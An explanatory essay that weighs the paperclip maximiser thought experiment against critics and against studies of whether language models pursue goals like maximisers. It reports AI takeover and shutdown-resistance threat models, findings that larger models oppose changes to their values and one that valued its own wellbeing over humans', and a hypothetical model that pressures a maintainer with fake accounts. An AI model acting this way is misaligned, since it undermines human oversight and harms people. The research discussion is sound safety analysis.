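A more general complaint is that we can learn nothing from cases so remote from ordinary life. Moral philosophers have argued about this for years, since they often test principles on cases with ray guns or creatures that don't exist. Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, considers two arguments against the practice. The first is that moral principles are meant to guide us in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. Elster thinks this argument is seriously flawed. He is more sympathetic to the second, that we can't imagine outlandish cases properly. Even if our moral judgement might work well in a strange world, we can't apply it to a case we have failed to imagine.

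The reasoning about what the machine would do mostly avoids this problem, because it doesn't ask for a moral judgement. We can work out that a second factory yields 710,000 paperclips in a year instead of 365,000 without picturing the machine's inner life. The problem recurs when readers rely on imagination instead of working out the consequences. Henson pictured a machine that started to think about what paperclips are for, which is what a person in its place would do. Elster's point also gives us a reason to distrust our feelings about whether a universe of contented paperclip makers would be better than an empty one, since nobody can imagine 20 billion galaxies of anything.

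*A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) argues that a thought experiment's legitimacy depends less on how far-fetched it is than on whether the argument around it is logical and allows for the way practical problems depend on circumstances. By that standard, the paperclip scenario is a fair reply to a claim about every possible mind, but a poor basis for policy unless it comes with evidence about actual AI systems.

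Erik J. Larson raised a different doubt in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?*, an essay published in the magazine Engelsberg Ideas in October 2026. He argued that such thought experiments reveal "less about artificial intelligence than about our own intuitions and fears". In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* had made a similar argument about tales of AI systems that seize resources and manipulate people.

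Larson places the paperclip maximiser in a long tradition of thought experiments. In 1714 the philosopher Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking inside would see parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained perception. Einstein, at 16, imagined keeping pace with a ray of light and asked what he would see. Newton watched an apple fall and asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon.

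People could check the answer to Newton's question. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple was. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the apple's, and it is. There is no such measurement for Leibniz's mill, so philosophers still disagree about what it shows.

Researchers can test some parts of the paperclip story, such as whether an AI system gathers resources it doesn't need or resists being switched off. They can't yet test what a superintelligence would do, and Larson's suspicion has more force there because readers have little except their intuitions to go on. But even a story that reveals our fears can be right about machines, since some of the things people fear, such as fire, are dangerous.

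### Pinker: too clever to conquer, too stupid to understand

Steven Pinker thinks the story refutes itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which he adapted from a 2018 book, he lists the paperclips alongside an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam and another that makes people happy with dopamine drips. He argues that all these stories require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

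The second half of this objection fails because someone can understand a wish without sharing it, as Bostrom pointed out in reply to a similar objection. A tax adviser can know exactly what legislators intended and still use a loophole. People who understand evolution know that sexual desire exists because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

Pinker's own account of intelligence supports this reply. He writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" to show that a clever machine needn't want power. By the same reasoning, it needn't want what we want. He also argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. That may be so, but the machine would be balancing its own goals, which might not include human survival.

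In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes, Pinker says that a system with one goal and no regard for any other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. Calling the machine stupid doesn't make it safer if it can still outwit everyone. Giving it more goals doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose that it has a hundred, and maximises

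U = n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀₀

where n₁ is the number of paperclips, n₂ the number of staples, and so on through ninety-eight other products. More matter and energy still raise U, and people still don't appear in it. A hundred and first term for human welfare might save us, but only if it carried enough weight. If the matter and energy that keep a person alive would add more to U as staples, the machine makes staples.

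Pinker's argument about testing is stronger. He points out that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that gloomy predictions underestimate the norms and institutions through which societies control their inventions. These points make the forecast less likely but don't affect the counterexample. How much less likely depends on whether a test can expose a machine that behaves well only until nobody can switch it off, as a patient maximiser would.

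The answer also depends on how fast the machine learns. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that if an AI learns gradually, its builders can wait until it understands what people want, then use that understanding to set its goals while it is still too weak to resist. If it improves quickly and unpredictably, it might escape before they get the chance, so they have to specify its goals before it starts to learn. The post finds that deep networks have not made sudden leaps below human level, and suggests that this may be enough to get the goals right at the start. Part of Pinker's objection would then hold, because careful builders could use a machine's understanding to help make it safe, even though understanding alone doesn't make it safe.

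One part of Pinker's case is out of date. He wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an artificial general intelligence. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues described AI that can do anything a human can as the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies.

### Chiang: a portrait of corporations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang believes that corporations are already machines like the paperclip maximiser. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from a variant that Elon Musk told a journalist, in which an AI that picks strawberries ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints extracts in which Chiang asks why so many technologists take this scenario seriously when it sounds absurd to most people. He suggests that they are used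 to companies that grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the consequences.

Chiang finds it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human yet never step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea, as most adults have done. He calls this ability insight. The people who run corporations presumably have it, he writes, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists' fears of superintelligence are probably sincere but reflect their inability to see moderation as a virtue. He worries far more about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

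In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) accepts that corporations resemble future AIs, describing both as optimisers that may know what people value without caring about it. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, Alexander argues that the resemblance is not evidence about whether dangerous AI will exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that they are impossible.

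He also objects to explaining a belief as a projection by the people who hold it, because any belief can be explained that way. In his parody, physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the money at their universities. He adds that the history is wrong, since the idea came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

*Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply, argues that Chiang never settles whether AI is a problem. If he thinks the fear is absurd because technologists have generalised from their own companies, he ought to show that those companies don't have such power, but he insists that they do, which makes the fear look more reasonable. The economist also doubts that Facebook is a machine obsessed with placing advertisements. Facebook probably has no paid version because users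 wouldn't pay more than it earns from showing them ads, and it appears to keep the ads at a level they will tolerate.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point and that Chiang was using AI to write about capitalism. One observed that corporations are also the most likely to build powerful AI, so their incentives are part of the AI problem. Chiang's later remarks fit the view that he was writing about capitalism. In an interview quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he says that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

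Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove incomprehensible theorems. The mathematician example weakens his case, because Minsky's hypothetical theorem-proving machine took over the Earth to get more computing power. Another of Alexander's readers wrote that such a mathematician would use the atoms in your body to enlarge its brain. Still, Chiang is right that we can't infer a superintelligence's goals from the definition alone.

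His comparison works best as an illustration. A company can know what its customers value and pursue something else, even though hardly anyone who works there means harm. The comparison is weaker as a guide to what a superintelligence would do, because a paperclip maximiser would eventually stop needing the workers and customers that even the most ruthless company depends on.

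## Whether real AI systems behave like maximisers

On the representative reading, the paperclip story is about any powerful AI that pursues a goal that takes no account of people. How likely such an AI is depends partly on how AI systems acquire and pursue goals. Today's systems offer some evidence about this, mostly from language models, the technology behind chatbots.

### Too much of a good thing

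Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, took the paperclip maximiser as their starting point and asked whether language models share its fault. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four tasks in which having too much of something is harmful or hardly worthwhile:

- keep one quantity near a target while it drifts at random, much as a body keeps its temperature steady
- do the same with two independent quantities
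- harvest food from a supply that grows back
- collect two goods, each of which is worth less the more of it one has.

Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did ten runs of every task. After each step, the model read the new levels and its reward.

Both models mostly managed a single target but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise 287 units above its target by step 28, when it should have been adding nothing. Soon afterwards it added 15, 20 and 25 units on successive steps and, apart from a few interruptions, kept increasing the amount by 5 each time. At step 99 it added 325, which left the quantity almost 11,000 units too high.

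In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing ten units fairly evenly between the two goods. By step 11 it was putting all ten into the first good, and it ended with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 of one good and 1,105 of the other.

To see why balance matters, suppose that the score is the sum of the square roots of the two totals. Haiku's lopsided collection then scores less than an even one of the same size:

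√1,076 + √154 ≈ 45.2

√615 + √615 ≈ 49.6

If the score were the total number of units, both collections would score 1,230, and neglecting one good would not lower the score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train models on simple sums of this kind.

They conclude that language models are, underneath, still "biased towards being single-objective and unbounded". The runs don't fully justify that conclusion. In the two-target task, the reward fell as a quantity moved away from its target, so a machine that maximised its reward would have stopped adding at once. GPT-4o mini kept adding more as its reward fell. Another of their explanations fits this run at least as well. A language model predicts how a text continues, so it may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, such as continuing 15, 20 and 25 with 30, instead of following its instructions.

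The study is also small. Both models are from 2024 and weak by present standards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published excerpts from failed runs without giving failure rates, and some runs went well to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe the two-target results more mildly, saying that the models only sometimes neglected the other target.

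In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. These models failed to keep pursuing a goal, which is the opposite of the problem with a paperclip maximiser.

### Preferences that fit together

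A maximiser needs a utility function, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer.

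If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no utility function can describe its preferences, because x would need a higher utility than itself. Answering by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function that allows for some wavering. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

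P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the utility of x averages 1, that of y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. These utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as a maximiser would.

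An agent can have consistent preferences without acting to maximise them, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would do so every time. The models also only stated their choices, and didn't have to give up anything to save a painting.

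Consistency alone is weak evidence of danger, since a kind person with settled values would pass the same tests. The models' actual preferences matter more, and the results there are mixed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as instrumental convergence would predict, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. But larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. These preferences look more like a distorted mixture of human concerns than a single arbitrary goal.

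The models also differed from a paperclip maximiser in how they valued quantities. When an outcome was a number N of something, its utility often closely followed the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Going from 10 units to 100 then adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose that a machine with this kind of utility has a million paperclips and could try for 10²⁷, but would have only one left if it failed. With a probability of success p, it does better to try only if

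p × ln(10²⁷) > ln(10⁶), which means p > 6 ÷ 27 ≈ 22%

A machine whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips would take the same gamble at odds of one in a billion trillion. A machine with logarithmic utility still gains utility from every extra paperclip, but it needs decent odds before it risks what it has. Nobody knows whether the logarithmic curve would hold for a far more capable system, or for quantities anywhere near that large.

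The results on time are less comforting. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of t divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt. With k at 1% a year, a paperclip in a thousand years would still be worth an eleventh of one today, whereas with a steady discount of 1% a year it would be worth practically nothing. We can't infer how a machine would value the next thousand years from choices about money over five years, and people discount hyperbolically too. But this pattern gives no assurance that a model would ignore the distant future.

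### Consistent errors and random ones

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the paperclip fear assumes a superintelligence will be "supercoherent". Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are by contrast a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives. He later joined a team that looked for the same thing in AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

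error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half averages 100, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Both models are off by 10 every time, but only the first always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues use the term *error-incoherence* for the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

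Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, adapting the formula to each type of task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is only partly because harder questions take longer. When they compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. On one question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

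The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably over many steps.

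Hägele and colleagues infer that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A LessWrong critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this inference relies on two different meanings of "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never makes a mistake, but it counts as highly incoherent because more than 99.9% of its error is variance. It could still be extremely good at achieving its goals. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing whatever the input. The critique also disputes the emphasis on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of error due to variance fell as models grew on four of five groups of questions, and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

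The objection about meaning is sound. Error-incoherence describes what an error consists of, not how large it is. A paperclip maximiser whose route to the asteroids varied slightly each time would still use them up. A reply from the paper's side conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

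When the models tested fail at long, hard tasks, they tend to fail differently on each attempt, which is some evidence that they are not single-mindedly pursuing a wrong goal. But that could change, because there are ways to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, variance makes up 90% of its error. Averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to about 0.28, or 22% of the remaining error, so most of that error would be consistent.

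A machine that acts in the world usually can't undo its actions and average them, but it can check its work. AI companies are also trying hard to build systems that stay reliable over long tasks. None of these experiments used models newer than spring 2025, so the results may already understate how steadily the best systems can pursue a goal.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined right answers, so they also left out one source of consistent error, a badly chosen training objective. They worry that where developers do choose the objective badly, that choice will come to account for most of the error as models improve in other respects. A capable model would then reliably do what its training rewarded, which is the danger in the factory version of the paperclip story.

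A model can also behave badly while pursuing a task people have set it. Suppose people ask a model to get its code into a software project, and it creates fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. That wouldn't be evidence of maximisation, because the model might stop once the project accepted the code, whereas a maximiser would keep seeking more.

### Many goals instead of one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models are more psychologically complex than an agent with a single goal. MIRI replied that complexity doesn't make an AI's goals safe.

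If AI models have many conflicting motives, they are less likely to put all the matter within reach to a single use, which counts against the paperclip maximiser as a forecast. But people could still lose out to a powerful system with conflicting goals if none of those goals gave them enough weight.

A commenter on the Hot Mess critique made the second point with two comparisons. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable. Similarly, a person living next to an anthill doesn't need one overriding ambition to be a threat to the colony. Someone with dozens of interests, none involving ants, may still build a patio over the nest.

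The comparison is incomplete because developers can shape a model's values, whereas ants had no part in forming human ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried this by training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training data. This is encouraging for current models, but the method depends on people noticing which values need changing while they can still change them.

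### What forecasters expect

Experiments on present models can't measure how likely a future catastrophe is. We have only people's estimates of that, and those estimates answer very different questions.

The most recent large set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

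| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is closer to the AI in the paperclip story. Under the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

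These are all estimates of catastrophe rather than extinction, and a disaster that killed one person in eight would count. AI killing everyone within five years would also count, so a consistent forecaster can't think sudden extinction is more likely than catastrophe. But a decline spread over a century might never meet the definition.

The large surveys that did ask about extinction are older. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was about 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that survey and reported the complaint that a preoccupation with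 speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't bear on whether the 5% is accurate.

Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey on policy favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how large they think the risk is, because one researcher might want to slow down over a 1% risk and another only over a 30% risk.

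Individual estimates are often higher. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his figure with several others. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Of these estimates, only Hubinger's specifies both an outcome and a deadline.

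Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years corresponds to a steady risk of about 1% a year. The expert panel's 5% by 2050, in the rapid scenario, corresponds to about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's estimate is therefore roughly five times as high, even though it is for the death of everyone and the panel's is for the death of a tenth of the population. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, because the narrower outcome has the higher estimate.

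We shouldn't treat these figures as very precise. Axios observes that within an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, the way an insurer checks the risk of fire against past fires.

### Why none of these figures is about paperclips

Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI combine many ways it could happen. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for everything from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists paperclip factories alongside an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. People could start either of the last two with the help of an AI that has no goals of its own.

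Suppose that someone's 10% consists of these parts:

- 4% for people using AI as a weapon
- 2% for accidents caused by erratic systems
- 4% for a powerful AI that pursues goals which leave people out.

This person gives the representative reading a probability of 4%, and the literal reading only the part of that 4% in which the goal is paperclips. Someone else could also say 10% but mean only war and engineered disease, giving the representative reading a probability of zero. They would give the same survey answer but disagree about whether anything like a paperclip maximiser will ever exist. None of the published figures comes with a breakdown that would distinguish these two views.

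## When "that is absurd" is a reason and when it is not

Many critics of the paperclip scenario give no probability at all. They call it absurd and leave it there. But "that is absurd" can mean any of four things:

- the scenario contradicts itself, which a critic shows by *reductio ad absurdum*
- the conclusion is so hard to believe that one of the premises must be false
- the scenario is unlike anything familiar, so it is improbable
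- the scenario is laughable.

A real contradiction would end the debate, and a joke leaves it where it was.

### Deriving a contradiction

In a strict reductio, a critic assumes that a claim is true and derives a contradiction from it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, gives division by zero as an example. Suppose that x is not 0 and that x ÷ 0 equals some number Q. Then

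x = 0 × Q = 0

which contradicts the assumption that x is not 0, so there is no such number.

For a reductio to disprove an assumption, its steps must be valid and its other assumptions must be true, because a contradiction shows only that at least one assumption is false. In this example, the other assumptions are rules of arithmetic. A reductio about future machines would also need assumptions about engineers and institutions, which are much less certain.

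Pinker calls the paperclip story "self-refuting" in Popular Science, but people can be brilliant at design and careless about testing without contradiction. To derive a contradiction, he would need a further premise, such as "anyone able to build this machine would test it well enough to find the fault". The scenario's defenders would deny that premise, which is a claim about how engineers behave and what tests can detect. Rescher distinguishes strict reductio, which ends in a contradiction, from looser arguments that end in something false or merely implausible. Pinker's argument ends in something implausible, so it can lower the scenario's probability but can't rule it out.

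### A conclusion that is harder to believe than its denial

People often reject an argument before they can say what is wrong with it. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because each time he covers half of the remaining distance, the other half is still left. People have seen runners finish, so they can be sure the argument contains a mistake even if they can't find it.

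This is a sound way to reason, but *What makes the reductio ad absurdum an important tool for rationality* (1998) points out that we can be only as certain that the premise is false as we are that the conclusion is false. We can't watch the next century as we can watch a race, so confidence that no AI will destroy us has to come from something other than observation.

Probabilities show how much a critic takes on. If some premises together imply a conclusion, then

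P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

Suppose a forecast has five premises, each with a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who gives the conclusion only a 1% chance must therefore give at least one premise less than 90%, even if they don't yet know which one. If they spread their doubt evenly, they can give each premise at most about 40%. If they accept four of the premises at 90%, they can give the remaining one at most about 1.5%.

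Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, openly disputes the premises in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He argues that stories like the paperclip maximiser depend on a long series of ifs, and quotes the engineer Alan Winfield's list: we build an AI equal to a human, it comes to fully understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to pull the plug. Winfield calls the risk improbable but not impossible.

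The answer depends on numbers that neither man gives. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 0.03%. Even if one step fails, that rules out only this route to disaster. For instance, an AI that never understood its own workings might still become dangerous because people kept improving it.

Shermer adds that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". That is a fair reason to distrust people who announce the end of the world, but the historical record could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

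### When unfamiliarity misleads

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. It usually works, as when people reject claims that eggs unscramble themselves or water flows uphill. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, uses *absurdity bias* for the error of relying on that judgement when better information should override it. He suspects that people object more strongly when a plan depends on the absurd thing. For example, they would object more to the claim that a little blue man will catch you when you jump off a cliff than to the claim that you saw him yesterday.

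Yudkowsky describes three conditions under which the heuristic leads to error:

- **We know the underlying laws.** Most things fall, but anyone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation. In 1913 accusers charged the radio pioneer Lee de Forest with fraud for telling investors that it would soon be possible to send a human voice across the Atlantic.
- **We have abstract evidence, such as statistics.** Yudkowsky's own example is the contested finding that extra spending on medicine brings no net benefit. A critic should look for faults in the studies, not just reply that medicine cures people.
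- **Surface appearances change over the period in question.** Yudkowsky thinks they usually do over fifty years, so the future tends to look absurd in advance.

He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as he knows, no surprise of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader replied that even this law needed an amendment, because nuclear reactions obey it only if we count mass as a form of energy.

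Parts of the paperclip story meet the first condition. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy, material and time a machine would need to take Mercury apart, and found that it could be done in 31 years. A critic who finds this ridiculous has to find fault with their assumptions, such as the 30-gram replicator. However, we can't work out from the laws of physics which goals an AI will have or whether its builders will notice a dangerous one.

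The third condition applies to any forecast that looks decades ahead. If today's experience is a poor guide to the 2070s, the strangeness of a paperclip maximiser is only weak evidence that there won't be one, but it still gives no reason to expect one. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had skipped the interesting question of which surface rules stay stable and for how long. People have traded and fought wars for thousands of years, for example, while their tools have changed beyond recognition.

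### Is crying "Absurd!" worse than admitting ignorance?

Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", so people would have done better to say "I don't know". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over all the possibilities, which gives a true-or-false claim a 50% chance of being true.

A logarithmic score can test this. For each claim, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and add up the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and worse forecasters score further below it. Suppose that someone judges ten absurd-sounding claims and one of them comes true. If they gave each claim a 1% chance, they score

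9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −4.70

Other probabilities give these results:

| Probability given to each claim | Score when one in ten comes true | Share that must come true before a coin flip does better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | −6.93 | – |
| 10% | −3.25 | 27% |
| 1% | −4.70 | 15% |
| 0.1% | −6.92 | 10% |
| One in a million | −13.82 | 5% |

The forecaster who says 1% scores better than a coin flip but worse than the one who says 10%. Compared with the 10% forecaster, the 1% forecaster gains a total of 0.86 on the nine false claims but loses 2.30 on the true one. Someone who says "one in a million" scores far worse than a coin flip because of the one true claim.

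Whether Yudkowsky is right therefore depends on how firmly people dismissed such claims and how many came true. One of his readers objected that claims that looked absurd a century ago and then came true are a "highly self-selected sample", and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had turned out right or very nearly right. Another reader quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

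Selection can make dismissals look much less reliable than they are. Suppose that in 1900 people gave each of 1,000 claims a 1% chance of being true, and 50 came true. Books about famous mistakes mention only those 50, so the dismissers seem to have been wrong every time. Over all 1,000 claims, their log score is about −240, compared with −199 for someone who said 5% each time and −693 for someone who said "I don't know" and gave each claim 50%. The dismissers were overconfident, but they did much better than someone who gave every claim even odds.

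Nobody has a full list of what people called absurd in 1900, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded 82,361 predictions by modern experts in advance, which prevents this kind of selection. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner (2015), *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of those they called certain did not. If "little or no chance" meant 1%, the experts did about as badly as if they had given each of those events a 50% chance. But Tetlock typically asked them about three possible outcomes, as *Expert Political Judgment* explains, so admitting ignorance meant giving each outcome a one-third chance. Giving events a 1% chance is less accurate than that once more than about 10% of them happen.

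These predictions concerned matters such as elections and economic growth, so they are better evidence about overconfidence than about absurdity. Yudkowsky reports even worse overconfidence in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Psychologists asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time, and those who gave odds of a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without good data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like twenty to one. He made the same sort of mistake himself when he gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he considered "complete gibberish" by 2006.

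Someone with no reason to favour any one of a thousand possible goals would give paperclips a probability of one in a thousand, not 50%, however strange or familiar the goal seems.

The reader who raised the problem of selection later separated two meanings of "absurd". A claim may lack surface plausibility, or its probability may be extremely low, say under 1%. The reader thought it reasonable to give a claim that lacks surface plausibility a somewhat lower probability, but not to call a long-range prediction almost impossible for that reason alone. The scores support this, because a modest discount loses little when it is wrong, whereas an extreme one can lose more than all the correct dismissals gain.

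### What the critics said

In June 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told journalists in Paris that the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The phrase itself is ridicule, but he also argued that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised a system was unsafe wouldn't build it. These are objections to the premise that nobody could stop the machine, and they deserve an answer.

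Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports that LeCun also rejected the idea that people could accidentally create a superintelligence that escaped their control, because that is "not the way anything works in the world". This argument relies almost entirely on the absurdity heuristic. He added that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested, which is the premise that Pinker's argument depends on.

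LeCun also compared the worry to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented it. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must be dangerous because they can't imagine a safe version. But if nobody in 1930 could judge the safety of turbojets, it is hard to see how anyone in 2023 could know that a superintelligence would be safe. At the same event, LeCun predicted that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years. More than three years later, the leading AI companies still rely on them. One wrong forecast doesn't refute his views on extinction, but it is a reason to give his arguments more weight than his confidence.

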